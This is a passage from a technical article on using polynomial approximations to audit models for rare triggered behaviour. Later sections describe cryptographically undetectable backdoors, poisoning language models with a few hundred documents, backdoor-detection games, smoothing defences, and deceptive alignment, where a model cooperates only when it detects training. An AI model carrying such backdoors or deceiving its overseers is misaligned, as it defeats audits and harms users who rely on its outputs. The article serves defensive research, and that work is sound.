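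## Polynomials that bound the function at every input

The low-degree part of the trigger rule is wrong on all eight trigger inputs, but another polynomial of low degree gets every input right. Let m be the number of the 20 pattern bits that an input matches, and take

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) · (19.5 − m).

When m is 19 or less, the second factor is positive, so the product has the sign of the majority vote. When m is 20, the second factor is −½ and the sign reverses. Since m equals 10 plus half the sum of the products aⱼyⱼ, the polynomial has degree 2 and only 63 terms. Its sign matches the trigger rule on all 8.4 million inputs. The coefficient on each term xᵢyⱼ is −aⱼ/2, so anyone could read the pattern from the coefficients.

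The low-degree part minimises the average error, but an auditor would rather have a polynomial that limits the error at every input. Samples alone aren't enough to find one. If mathematicians know a function's structure, they can construct such a polynomial and determine the degree required.

### Approximate degree

*On the Degree of Boolean Functions as Real Polynomials* (Nisan and Szegedy, 1994) introduced the standard measure, approximate degree. The approximate degree of a function with outputs 0 and 1 is the least degree of a polynomial that comes within 1/3 of the function at every input. Replacing 1/3 with another constant between 0 and 1/2 changes the degree by at most a constant factor.

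The pattern detector A is 1 when m = 20 and 0 otherwise. Since m has degree 1 in the bits, any polynomial q(m) of degree k is also a polynomial of degree at most k in the bits. The task is therefore to find a q that is close to 0 at the whole numbers from 0 to 19 and about 1 at 20.

Chebyshev polynomials are good at such jumps. They start with T₀(t) = 1 and T₁(t) = t, and continue with

Tₖ₊₁(t) = 2t · Tₖ(t) − Tₖ₋₁(t).

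Between t = −1 and t = 1, Tₖ stays between −1 and 1. Beyond t = 1 it climbs with a slope of at least k². Nisan and Szegedy's construction, adapted from OR to the pattern detector, is

q(m) = Tₖ(m/19) / Tₖ(20/19).

This polynomial equals 1 at the pattern, and its absolute value is at most 1/Tₖ(20/19) at every other input. For k = 6, Tₖ(20/19) is about 3.55, so the error is at most about 0.28 at every input. A polynomial of degree 6 in 20 bits can have up to 60,460 coefficients.

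For n pattern bits, Tₖ(n/(n−1)) is at least 1 + k²/(n−1), because the slope of Tₖ is at least k² from 1 onward. A degree of 2√n, rounded up, therefore brings the error below 1/5.

The formula uses only half of the interval on which Tₖ is small, because m/19 is never negative. Using (2m − 19)/19 instead spreads the values of m from 0 to 19 over the whole interval and cuts the error at degree 6 to 0.13. Scaling q down slightly, so that the error at the pattern equals the largest error elsewhere, cuts it further to 0.12. With both changes, degree 3 is enough, because its error of 0.324 is just below the limit of 1/3.

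| Approximation of A | Degree | Largest error at any input | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0 | 0 | 1 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Low-degree part | 3 | 0.9987 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Chebyshev, adjusted | 3 | 0.32 | 0.035 |
| Chebyshev, Nisan and Szegedy's formula | 6 | 0.28 | 0.049 |
| Chebyshev, adjusted | 6 | 0.12 | 0.0067 |

The constant 0 has a mean squared error about 36,000 times smaller than the adjusted cubic's, although it ignores the pattern. A learner who ranks candidates by average error will therefore reject every approximation in the table that detects the trigger.

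### Why the square root is necessary

Nisan and Szegedy also proved that no polynomial of degree below √(n/6) comes within 1/3 of the detector at every input. Let p be a polynomial of degree d that does come this close. Averaging p over all inputs with the same number of matches, m, gives a polynomial in m alone, with degree at most d. The average is at most 1/3 at m = n − 1 and at least 2/3 at m = n, so its slope is at least 1/3 somewhere in between.

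A theorem of Markov's about derivatives then limits the slope. If a polynomial of degree d stays within a band of height h over an interval of length n, its slope there is at most d²h/n. At whole numbers, the averaged polynomial lies between −1/3 and 4/3, a band of height 5/3. Between whole numbers it can stray further, but by no more than half its largest slope s in either direction. So

s ≤ d² · (5/3 + s)/n.

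Because s is at least 1/3, rearranging gives d² ≥ n/6. For a pattern of 1,000 bits, the approximate degree is at least 13, and the adjusted Chebyshev polynomial shows it is at most 21.

For 20 bits, √(n/6) is only 1.8, but a short calculation rules out degree 2 as well. Every polynomial q of degree at most 2 satisfies

171·q(20) − 200·q(19) + 38·q(10) − 9·q(0) = 0,

as one can check for 1, m and m². If q is within e of the detector, then q(20) is at least 1 − e, and the other three values are at most e in size. So 171(1 − e) cannot exceed (200 + 38 + 9)e, and e is at least 171/418, or about 0.41. The 20-bit detector therefore has approximate degree exactly 3.

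Complexity theorists call such a set of weights a dual polynomial. Bun and Thaler (2017) explain in *A Nearly Optimal Lower Bound on the Approximate Degree of AC0* that whenever a function has high approximate degree, some dual polynomial proves a lower bound equal to that degree.

Low approximate degree is a much stronger property than spectral concentration. Nisan and Szegedy proved that a two-valued function with approximate degree D has exact degree at most 1,296 · D⁸. Spectral concentration implies no such limit, as majority shows. The constant is so large that the bound is useless for the 20-bit detector. But a proof that D stays fixed as n grows also limits the exact degree, and the guarantees about rare deviations required such a limit.

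If a function has exact degree D, each relevant bit matters on at least a 2⁻ᴰ fraction of inputs. For approximate degree D, Ambainis and de Wolf give only a weaker direct bound of 2^(−C·D²), for some constant C, and they show that OR nearly attains it. A polynomial with three-way interactions can therefore follow a function closely at every input, even if the function has an exception that occurs on one input in a million.

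### Polylogarithmic on average, nearly linear everywhere

The detector has degree 0 on average and about √n uniformly, which is a modest gap. For some functions with a very simple description, the gap is almost as large as possible.

Consider circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates in which each gate can take any number of inputs. Suppose a circuit has s gates and d layers, where d stays fixed as the number of inputs grows. Tal (2014), in *Tight Bounds on The Fourier Spectrum of AC0*, proves that its squared weight at degree k or higher is at most

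2 · 2^(−k/(C log s)^(d−1)), for some constant C.

A mean squared error of ε therefore needs a degree of order (log s)^(d−1) · log(1/ε), which is polylogarithmic in n when s is a fixed power of n.

Bun and Thaler showed that, for any fixed δ above 0, uniform approximation of such circuits can need degree of order n^(1−δ), though the circuits they use need more layers as δ shrinks. Every function of n inputs has degree at most n, so this is close to the maximum.

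Their method takes a function with approximate degree d and builds another, on slightly more inputs, with approximate degree at least of order n^(1/3) · d^(2/3). If d is n^(1/2), as for AND, repeated applications give n^(2/3), then n^(7/9), then n^(23/27), up to logarithmic factors. Each application moves the exponent a third of the remaining distance towards 1.

When the starting function is AND, the new function reads its input as a list of numbers and checks whether every number in a given range appears. A natural way to approximate this function is to treat it as an AND of ORs, one for each number in the range. Bun and Thaler prove their lower bound by showing that this approach is, in a suitable sense, close to the best one.

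Sherstov (2022), in *The Approximate Degree of DNF and CNF Formulas*, removed the need for many layers. His functions join "and" clauses with a single "or". Each clause has a constant number of inputs, and the number of clauses grows only polynomially, but the approximate degree is still of order n^(1−δ). The theorem that Lecomte and Tan start from implies that formulas with such short clauses are concentrated up to a degree of order log(1/ε), so the degree needed for 1% mean squared error does not grow with n.

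Allowing a larger uniform error barely lowers the worst-case degree. The constant ½ is within ½ of any function with outputs 0 and 1, but Sherstov proves that reducing the error to ½ − 1/n^C, for any fixed C, can require degree nearly linear in n.

These results concern circuits, and a neural network can be more powerful than a small circuit with few layers. For example, a single threshold neuron can compute majority, but Tal shows that for large n, a small constant-depth circuit agrees with majority on barely more than half of all inputs. The lower bounds still apply to any network that computes one of Sherstov's functions, and a network with two layers of threshold neurons can do that.

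### Good under every distribution

An average-case guarantee covers only one distribution. If a function has a good low-degree approximation under every distribution, including those concentrated on rare inputs, then a single low-degree polynomial approximates it well at every input.

Consider a game in which one player chooses an input x, the other chooses a polynomial p of degree at most d, and the second player's loss is |f(x) − p(x)|. Suppose that for every distribution over x, some polynomial has average error at most e. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then implies that the second player can draw p from a single distribution whose expected error is at most e at every input. Averaging the coefficients over that distribution gives one polynomial of degree at most d with error at most e at every input.

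The dual polynomial for the 20-bit detector gives the hardest input distribution for polynomials of degree 2. Under this distribution, the exact pattern has probability 171/418, or 41%. Inputs with 19 matches have a total probability of 48%, those with 10 matches 9%, and the input with none 2%, with each group's probability spread evenly over its inputs. The constant 0 has a mean absolute error of 0.41 under this distribution, and no polynomial of degree 2 does better. An input drawn from it is the pattern or one flip away about nine times in ten, compared with about 20 times in a million for a uniformly random input.

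Meka and colleagues describe a related principle, due to Yao, about polynomials that equal f exactly with high probability. Suppose that for every distribution over inputs, some polynomial of degree at most d equals f with probability above 1 − ε. Then there is a distribution over polynomials of degree at most d such that, at every input, a polynomial drawn from it equals f with probability above 1 − ε.

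*Polynomial approximations, intro to extractors* (Bun, 2022) gives such a random polynomial for OR. The construction, adapted to the pattern detector, works as follows.

1. Guess roughly how many pattern bits are wrong: 1, 2 to 3, 4 to 7, and so on.
2. For each guess, choose a random set of bits, small enough that if the guess is right, the set often contains exactly one wrong bit. Bun shows that this happens with probability at least 1/6.
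3. For each set, form the factor 1 − c, where c is the number of wrong bits in the set. It is zero when c = 1.
4. Multiply the factors for all the guesses together.

When every bit is right, each c is 0 and the product is 1. Otherwise, any set with exactly one wrong bit makes the product 0. Repeating the procedure with fresh random sets and multiplying the results makes failure as rare as desired. The total degree is of order log n · log(1/ε). For a pattern of 1,000 bits and a 1% chance of failure at any given input, 26 rounds of ten factors are enough, so the degree is 260 instead of 1,000.

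When this polynomial fails, its error can be very large. If 500 bits are wrong, the largest random set contains about 250 of them and its factor is about −249. Such rare, huge values would dominate an average of many such polynomials, so the method does not produce one fixed polynomial that is close to the function at every input.

### Polynomials above and below

An auditor who worries about dangerous behaviour may need only a polynomial that never falls below the behaviour's true value and is close to it on average. Such polynomials exist at much lower degree than uniform approximations, which must be close at every input.

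These polynomials come from the study of pseudorandomness, where a central question is how much true randomness an algorithm needs. A distribution is k-wise independent if any k of its bits behave like independent fair coin flips, even if larger groups of bits are dependent. A polynomial of degree at most k has the same average under every such distribution as under the uniform one, because each of its terms involves at most k bits.

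For other functions the average can differ greatly. Suppose that inputs to the pattern detector arise as follows:

- With probability 1/40, the 20 bits equal the pattern.
- With probability 1/40, every bit is the opposite of the pattern.
- Otherwise, exactly ten bits match, chosen at random.

Any three of these bits are distributed exactly like three fair coin flips, so an auditor who examines every group of three will find nothing unusual. But the trigger appears in one in 40 inputs, more than 26,000 times as often as under the uniform distribution.

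Bun (2022), in *Bounded Independence Fools AC0*, explains that a small mean squared error does not rule out such changes, because a k-wise independent distribution may put most of its weight on inputs where the approximation is wrong. Bazzi found the remedy: a pair of polynomials l and u of degree at most k, with

l(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ u(x) at every input x,

and with averages under the uniform distribution that differ from the average of f by at most ε. Researchers call them sandwiching polynomials. If D is any k-wise independent distribution and U is the uniform one, then

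E_D[f] ≤ E_D[u] = E_U[u] ≤ E_U[f] + ε.

The first step holds because u is never below f, and the second because u has degree at most k. The lower polynomial gives the matching lower bound. Bun adds that, conversely, if no k-wise independent distribution changes the average of f by more than ε, then sandwiching polynomials of degree k exist.

Bazzi used the lemma in 2007 to handle formulas that are an "or" of "and" clauses. In 2009 Braverman proved that polylogarithmic independence is enough for every small circuit of constant depth. By the converse, Sherstov's formulas therefore have sandwiching polynomials of polylogarithmic degree, even though a uniform approximation needs nearly linear degree. Tal's bounds on the high-degree tail improved Braverman's result, and Harsha and Srinivasan later reduced the necessary independence to (log s)^(O(d)) · log(1/ε).

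Braverman's proof in *Poly-logarithmic Independence Fools Bounded-Depth Boolean Circuits* combines two approximations that are inadequate on their own. For any input distribution, there is a polynomial that equals the circuit's output on most inputs but may be hugely wrong on the rest. A second small circuit can flag the inputs where this polynomial errs. The second approximation is the low-degree part of this circuit, which is close to it in mean square because the circuit also has constant depth.

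Multiplying the original polynomial by an approximate version of "not flagged" shrinks the huge errors. In Bun's presentation, the last step replaces the product q with 1 − (1 − q)², which never exceeds 1. The result is a lower bound for a slightly altered function that outputs 1 on every flagged input, and flagged inputs are rare under both distributions. Spectral concentration therefore helps prove a guarantee for rare inputs, but only because someone can also describe where the errors are.

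### A limit on the rate of a dangerous behaviour

Let B(x) be 1 when a model behaves dangerously on input x and 0 otherwise, and let u be a polynomial of degree at most k that is never below B. For any distribution Q whatsoever,

Pr_Q[B = 1] ≤ E_Q[u] = Σ û(S) · E_Q[x^S], summed over sets S of at most k inputs.

The right-hand side depends only on the averages of products of at most k inputs, called low-order moments. Unlike a density-ratio bound, this bound requires no limit on how much more likely any single input has become. It also holds for every distribution with the same low-order moments, including one that an adversary designs.

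For the trigger, the obvious choice of u equals 1 when three particular bits of the 20-bit pattern match, and 0 otherwise. It is never below A, because all 20 bits can match only if those three do. But its average over uniform bits is 1/8, so it proves only that the trigger appears in at most 12.5% of inputs, when the true figure is about one in a million.

Better polynomials use all 20 bits. For example, m(m − 10)²/2,000, also of degree 3, equals 1 when m is 20, is never negative, and averages 1/40 over uniform bits. No polynomial of degree 3 can certify a lower rate from these moments, because the trigger appears in one input in 40 under the three-part distribution above.

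At higher degrees, squaring the truncated detector works well. Truncating the detector at degree t leaves N terms, which add up to N · 2⁻²⁰ at the pattern. Dividing the truncated detector by this sum and squaring the result gives a polynomial of degree 2t that is never negative and equals 1 at the pattern. Its average over uniform bits is 1/N by Parseval's identity.

The table also shows what happens after the shift in which each pattern bit is correct with probability 0.9.

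| Upper polynomial | Degree | Certified rate, uniform bits | Certified rate after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check three pattern bits | 3 | 12.5% | 73% |
| (m − 9)(m − 10)/110 | 2 | 4.5% | 67% |
| m(m − 10)²/2,000 | 3 | 2.5% | 61% |
| Square of detector cut off at degree 3 | 6 | 0.07% | 35% |
| True rate | – | 0.0001% | 12% |

The limits are loose, but they remain valid after the shift. An auditor who tracked any of them on new inputs would see it rise steeply, while the squared weight of the tail would not change because it describes the old distribution.

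Some behaviours have an obvious upper polynomial. Suppose a model misbehaves only when at least one of 50 known combinations of three features is present. The sum of the detectors for these combinations is a polynomial of degree 3 that is at least 1 whenever the model misbehaves. If each combination occurs in 0.01% of inputs, the misbehaviour rate is at most 0.5%, however the features are related. Sherstov uses the same sum to show that his formulas have a simple one-sided approximation, which is 0 where the formula is 0 and at least 1, with no upper limit, where the formula is 1.

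The hard part is proving that u is never below B. As with a limit on exact degree, the proof would have to come from analysing the network, not from samples. An auditor who can recognise the behaviour on every input received could simply count how often it occurs, so the polynomial is most useful for inputs nobody has seen.

### Testing for a shift before trusting a model

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) uses low-order moments to detect distribution shift. A learner receives labelled examples from a training distribution P and unlabelled inputs from a new distribution Q. It must then either reject or output a rule that, with high probability, has low error under Q. The learner may reject only if it detects a shift, so it must almost always output a rule when the two input distributions are the same.

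An ordinary alarm for distribution shift may go off at a harmless change and miss a harmful one. When this learner accepts, its rule comes with a performance guarantee. It may still reject a rule that would have worked, because rejection means only that the learner could not certify the rule.

The test can be a comparison of moments, and sandwiching polynomials explain why it works. Suppose that f lies between polynomials l and u of degree at most k, and that the average of (u − l)² under P is at most ε. This is stricter than Bazzi's condition, which limits only the average gap. If P and Q agree on every moment up to degree 2k, then

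E_Q[(f − l)²] ≤ E_Q[(u − l)²] = E_P[(u − l)²] ≤ ε.

So l is close to f under both distributions. Let p be the polynomial of degree at most k that the learner fitted to the training data. The square of p − l also has degree at most 2k, so its average is the same under P and Q. By the triangle inequality, the root-mean-square error of p can grow by at most 2√ε when the inputs change from P to Q. This guarantee only requires that l and u exist for every function under consideration, so the learner never has to find them.

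In practice the learner compares sample averages, so it must allow for small differences and needs enough data to keep them small. Klivans and colleagues use this approach for decision trees and intersections of halfspaces (regions bounded by several flat surfaces), among others, when the training inputs are uniformly random bits or follow a normal distribution.

Suppose a learner trains on a sample with no trigger inputs, outputs the plain majority and guarantees an error of at most 1%. If its test compares only moments up to degree 3, it accepts the three-part distribution above, on which the majority is wrong 2.5% of the time. Moments up to degree 4 are enough, because exact agreement limits the trigger to one input in 211. But the test has to cover every set of bits that could form the pattern, which with 1,000 features means comparing about 42 billion averages. Limiting the trigger to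 one input in 1,351 by the same method takes degree 6 and more than a quadrillion averages.

The guarantee also depends on the class of functions the learner considers. Klivans and colleagues define λ as the smallest sum of training error and test error that any single function in the class achieves. If λ is large, no function in the class fits both distributions well, and the guaranteed error bound grows with λ. The learner can't detect this problem from unlabelled inputs, because the correct labels may change while the inputs look the same.

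For example, suppose the true labels come from the trigger rule, but the class contains only functions of the three votes. After the shift to 0.9, even the best function in the class is wrong on 12% of the new inputs, so λ is about 0.12. A guarantee that allows for an error of λ still holds if the learner misses the trigger every time. An auditor can measure the failure by running the model on inputs from Q, but would then be finding the trigger through these runs, not through the test on unlabelled inputs.

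A learner that rejects after any detectable change would be of little use in a product whose inputs drift every week. The tolerant algorithms for covariate shift published in 2024 accept moderate shifts. They also cover a setting in which the learner abstains on individual suspicious inputs instead of rejecting the whole distribution. This suits a deployed system better because the system can pass a few unusual requests to a person and still answer the rest.

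## Rebuilding or smoothing the model to remove rare behaviour

An auditor who can't show that the high-degree tail is harmless can instead change the model so that the tail no longer affects its outputs. For the trigger rule, the auditor could deploy the rounded low-degree part, which returns the plain majority on all 8.4 million inputs. This works even if the auditor never learns that there was a trigger, which matters because some triggers are practically impossible to find.

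### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets someone who knows a secret change a model's output. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could then sell customers a service that guarantees approval by changing a few insignificant digits of the requested amount.

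One of their constructions works on any model. The company adds a check that changes the output if the input contains a valid hidden digital signature. Forging a signature without the secret key is computationally infeasible, so someone who can only run the model can't feasibly find an input on which it differs from the original. Seeing a few backdoored inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.

Another construction stays hidden even from someone who inspects all the weights and training data. The company follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the method's random numbers. No efficient algorithm can tell the result from an honestly trained model unless it can solve problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. The proof covers two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer.

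The same reasoning makes it hard to certify that a classifier resists small changes to its inputs. Even if a training method always produced robust classifiers, a backdoored version of one could pass every efficient test while some small change to each input would make it misclassify.

Further training may not remove the behaviour either, since the signature backdoor can survive it. An attacker can also plant a trigger in a language model without controlling its training, by getting a few hundred poisoned documents into the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore call for defences that neutralise a backdoor without detecting it.

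### Correcting errors without finding them

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare such a defence to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. They build on self-correction, a 1980s technique for getting correct answers from a program that is wrong on some inputs.

Their example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but fails on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y, we pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and use it again to add the two results. The three calls are all correct about 61% of the time. Repeating this with new random values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

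A similar trick works for a Boolean function with a single term, x^S. Suppose a model f computes this product correctly except on one input in a million, and the exceptions may include the very input x that we care about. We choose a random input u and write x·u for the input whose bits are xᵢuᵢ. If the model is right at both x·u and u, then

f(x·u) · f(u) = x^S · u^S · u^S = x^S.

Each of the two points, taken alone, is a uniformly random input, so for any x the answer is wrong for at most two choices of u in a million. This holds even if an attacker decides where the errors are, because the attacker has no control over where we evaluate the model.

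### Keeping only the large coefficients

For functions with several terms, Goldwasser and colleagues use a method with three steps:

1. Search the suspect model for terms with large coefficients.
2. Discard the model's own values for these coefficients and estimate them again from clean labelled examples.
3. Return the sum of these terms and nothing else, rounded to its sign if the outputs should be −1 or 1.

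The first step uses the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which runs the model on chosen inputs. Like the search by Reing and colleagues, it repeatedly splits the collection of all sets and drops any part with little squared weight. Each part consists of the sets that contain a particular group T of the first k inputs, none of the other first k inputs, and any of the rest. The part's total squared weight is the average of

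f(v, w) · f(v′, w) · v^T · v′^T,

where v and v′ are independent random settings of the first k inputs, and w is a random setting of the rest that both evaluations share. A sample of such pairs is enough to estimate it. Few parts can survive at any stage, because the squared weights of a two-valued function add up to 1. At most 16 separate parts, for example, can have squared weight of 1/16 or more.

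The theorem applies to functions that Goldwasser and colleagues call τ-heavy, meaning that every non-zero coefficient has size at least τ. It assumes that:

- the inputs are uniformly random bits, and the correct labels lie between −1 and 1;
- some τ-heavy function h has mean squared error at most ε₀ against the correct labels;
- the suspect model f also has mean squared error at most ε₀ against them;
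- ε₀ is at most (τ/6)².

Then, for any ε₁ above ε₀, the method returns a function with mean squared error at most ε₁, except with negligible probability. The distribution of the returned function is also almost exactly the same whichever f the method starts from. This second guarantee provides the security, because it leaves the supplier of f almost no influence over the result.

The proof compares f with h. Both are within √ε₀ of the labels in root-mean-square distance, so they are within 2√ε₀ of each other. By Parseval's identity, each coefficient of f differs from the corresponding coefficient of h by at most 2√ε₀, which is at most τ/3. Every term of h therefore has a coefficient of at least 2τ/3 in f, and every other term has a coefficient of at most τ/3. The search keeps every term with a coefficient above 2τ/3 and none with one below τ/2, so it finds exactly the terms of h. After the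 search, the method uses only clean data.

#### The trigger example

The plain majority has four coefficients, each of size ½, so it is τ-heavy with τ = ½. The theorem then allows a mean squared error of up to (1/12)², or about 0.0069. The trigger rule's error against the plain majority is 0.0000038, well within the limit.

The trigger rule's other coefficients are all tiny, so at most four parts survive each stage. The search needs fewer than 200 weight estimates to find the four majority terms among 8.4 million.

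The auditor then estimates the four coefficients from clean examples. Using 163 examples gives at least a 95% chance that every estimate is within ¼ of the true value. In that case, the four errors add up to less than 1, so the rounded result equals the majority at every input, including the eight that triggered the reversal. An auditor would have to test 3.1 million random inputs to have the same chance of seeing the trigger at least once.

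The method also removes a less precise trigger. If the reversal happens whenever at most three of the 20 bits are wrong, it affects 1,351 of the 2²⁰ patterns, or 0.13% of inputs. The mean squared error is then 0.0052, still below the limit.

For two-valued functions, a direct argument allows much more error than the theorem does. If f and h disagree on a fraction p of inputs, their difference has size 2 there and 0 elsewhere, so no coefficient changes by more than 2p. The search finds the right terms whenever p is at most τ/6, which is 8.3% of inputs for the majority vote. Rebuilding therefore removes a reversal on any set of inputs below that size, regardless of which inputs are in the set.

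### What the theorem needs from the task

The auditor can check the model's accuracy. For τ = ½ and two-valued outputs, the theorem allows an error rate of up to 1 in 576. If the model makes no mistakes on about 1,700 clean examples, the auditor can be 95% confident that its error rate is within this limit. This check is easy to run because the sample doesn't need to contain the trigger.

The assumption about the correct labels is harder to justify. The labels must be close to a function with a few large coefficients, which is different from being concentrated at low degree. The product of all n inputs meets this requirement exactly, since its only nonzero coefficient has size 1, at degree n. The majority vote of 101 bits fails it, although most of its weight is at low degree. Its single-vote coefficients are about 0.08, so the theorem requires an error below 0.0002, but keeping only those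 terms leaves an error of 0.36.

If h has mean square 1 and k terms, its smallest squared coefficient is at most 1/k, so the theorem applies only if the error is at most 1/(36k), or 0.08% for 36 terms. The SPEX surrogates for language models had at least 36 terms on average and, except on the shortest film reviews, left far more than 0.08% of the variance unexplained. These surrogates approximate the models' outputs rather than correct labels, but their errors suggest that realistic language tasks are far from meeting the theorem's assumption.

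The second step estimates each coefficient as the average of the label times the term, which relies on the inputs being uniform. Suppose the three voters always agree in the clean data. Each of the four averages is then 1, and the method returns x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂x₃. This polynomial has the right sign when the vote is unanimous, but it equals 0 when the vote is split, so it gives no answer.

A version of the method that makes no assumptions about the input distribution cannot take much less work than training a new model. Goldwasser and colleagues derive this from a theorem that Feldman proved in 2009. If a learning method has to work under every input distribution, running a model on chosen inputs gives it no real advantage over random labelled examples, because the learner can draw one large sample, treat it as the whole distribution, and look up the answer to every query in that sample.

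Under uniform inputs, the saving can be very large. Suppose the correct rule is two-valued, has degree at most 10 and draws on 1,000 features. Its coefficients are multiples of 1/512, so it is τ-heavy with τ = 1/512. To learn it, the Low-Degree Algorithm must estimate about 2.7 × 10²³ coefficients, while the search in the suspect model keeps at most about a million. Computer scientists conjecture that no polynomial-time method can learn such rules from random examples alone when the degree grows like log n.

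### Correcting one answer at a time

Rebuilding the whole model is unnecessary if a user wants only a few trustworthy answers. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a local method for models whose correct outputs are close to a polynomial of degree at most d. Here the inputs are real numbers, drawn uniformly from a bounded convex region in n dimensions. To get a clean answer at a point x*, the method proceeds as follows:

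1. Choose a random point in the region, and draw the line from x* through it to the boundary.
2. Choose d more points on that line, in such a way that each point taken alone is uniformly distributed over the region.
3. Run the model at all d + 1 points, fit a polynomial of degree d in one variable, and read off its value at x*.
4. Repeat with new lines and take the median.

Each repetition needs d + 1 runs of the model, however large n is, and no clean data. A backdoor at x* has no effect unless the random points also fall on bad inputs. The model may be arbitrarily wrong on up to a 1/(20d) fraction of inputs.

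However, small errors elsewhere can grow by a factor of up to O(nd²)ᵈ. With 100 inputs and degree 2, the proof guarantees an error of at most 1 only if the model is normally accurate to about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. In many dimensions, nearly all the volume lies far from any given point. In a 100-dimensional ball centred on x*, half of the chosen points fall in the 0.7% of the line farthest from x*. The method has to extrapolate from there back to x*, which magnifies every error.

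No method that must recover the true polynomial can avoid growth of order n to a power proportional to d. In 100 dimensions, the degree-4 polynomial (1 − |x|²)² equals 1 at the centre of the unit ball but is below 0.01 on 99.5% of the ball. A model that always returns 0 is almost right on nearly every input, and its outputs do not show whether the correct value at the centre is 0 or 1. For linear functions with harmless symmetric noise in the labels, a refined method that also uses clean examples reduces the growth from order n to about n^0.9.

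The local method fits a polynomial to more than two points along a straight line. It can't be applied directly to on/off features, because a line passes through at most two points whose coordinates are all −1 or 1.

### Checking each input as it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, leave the model unchanged and ask whether a defender can recognise the trigger when it arrives. They describe a game with four steps:

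1. An attacker chooses an input distribution and an honest function f from some class.
2. Chance selects the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a function f* from the same class that differs from f at x*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input, or f* with x*, and has to say which. The defender can also read the function's full description.

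The attacker must choose f before seeing x*. Otherwise, f could be the function with the backdoor and f* the one without it, and the defender could not tell the original function from the altered one.

With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε, the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects, is far below 1 divided by the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the functions in the class can produce every combination of outputs. If it is a billion, the defender can win this reliably only when the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in a billion.

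The winning strategy resembles self-correction. The defender uses the suspect function to label a small random sample of inputs, learns a new function from that sample, and compares the two functions at the suspect input. The sample is small enough that it probably contains no input on which f and f* differ, so the new function is unlikely to have the backdoor. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote.

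This strategy takes exponential time in general. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for every class that can be learned efficiently. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, none exists for Boolean circuits of polynomial size, because an attacker can scramble a circuit so that even someone who reads all of it and has the trigger input can't tell that the circuit treats this input specially.

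For decision trees of limited size and uniform inputs, the defender only needs to count the questions the tree asks before it answers. A tree with few leaves rarely sends a random input down a long path, but it needs a long path to single out very few inputs. In the tree for the trigger rule, every trigger input takes at least 22 questions, so a defender who sets aside all inputs that take that many catches every trigger and only about three in a million random inputs.

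Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it uses information about how the function computes its answer. An example by Thomas Read shows that looking for unusual activity is not always enough. Read alters the formula "xₙ₋₁ and xₙ" on a single input, the trigger, and then rewrites it so that every gate still receives each combination of its inputs at least an eighth of the time, which means that no gate does anything rare even on the trigger.

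Christiano and colleagues let the attacker choose the task but not the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues, who use the Fourier method, do the reverse. An auditor who fears a deliberately planted trigger would usually want the Fourier method's guarantee.

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates only when there are signs of training. They acknowledge that such a model's triggers need not be random. They also doubt defences based on learning, because ordinary learning produced the deception in this scenario. A mechanistic defence might do better if it could recognise how the model detects that it is in training. The developer also has the whole training history, which the defender in the game lacks.

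### Averaging over noisy inputs

A much simpler way to weaken high-degree terms is to average the model's output over noisy copies of the input. As in the proof of the level-k inequality, each copy keeps each bit with probability ρ and otherwise redraws it at random, so it flips the bit with probability (1 − ρ)/2. The average value of a noisy bit is ρxᵢ. Since the bits are independent, a product of j noisy bits averages ρʲ times the original product. Written out for the whole function,

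T_ρ f(x) = Σ ρ^|S| · f̂(S) · x^S,

where T_ρ is called the noise operator. At ρ = 0.9, it multiplies coefficients of degree 1 by 0.9, those of degree 3 by 0.73 and those of degree 20 by 0.12.

At ρ = 0.9, each bit flips with probability 0.05. The smoothed pattern detector's value at its own pattern is the probability that none of the 20 bits flips, which is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The reversal would persist after rounding only if this probability were above ½. When the pattern is present and all three votes are 1, the smoothed trigger rule returns 0.28 where the original returned −1, and rounding to ±1 restores the majority vote. For a split vote, the value is 0.23 in the direction of the majority. Averaging over a couple of hundred noisy copies of the input is enough to get the sign right about 99% of the time.

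This success depends on how easily noise breaks the trigger. A 13-bit pattern survives the same noise with probability 0.51, so smoothing leaves its reversal of the vote in place. The trigger that tolerates three wrong bits survives with probability 0.98 if the pattern starts with no wrong bits, 0.79 if it starts with two, and 0.47 if it starts with three. Smoothing therefore reduces the number of patterns that reverse the vote from 1,351 to 211, whereas the Fourier method removes all of them.

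Machine-learning researchers use the same idea, under the name randomized smoothing, to protect classifiers against small malicious changes to an input. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that it fails against planted backdoors because it relies on the model being right at most points near the input, and an attacker can corrupt the model's output at all of those points without noticeably lowering average accuracy.

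More features make this easier for the attacker. With 1,000 bits, a trigger that tolerates 75 wrong bits affects fewer than one input in 10¹⁸⁰, but noise that flips 5% of the bits almost never disrupts it. More noise would remove it, but an attacker who knows the noise level can plan for that too. Goldwasser and colleagues warned in 2022 that an attacker might hide a backdoor that survives any noise that leaves the model useful on ordinary inputs. The Fourier method avoids this problem because it evaluates the model at random points across the whole input space.

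Heavy smoothing also damages legitimate high-degree behaviour. At ρ = 0.9, the product of 100 bits shrinks to about 0.00003 of its size. Its sign is still correct, but detecting that sign would take more than a billion noisy copies.

#### Smoothing by masking

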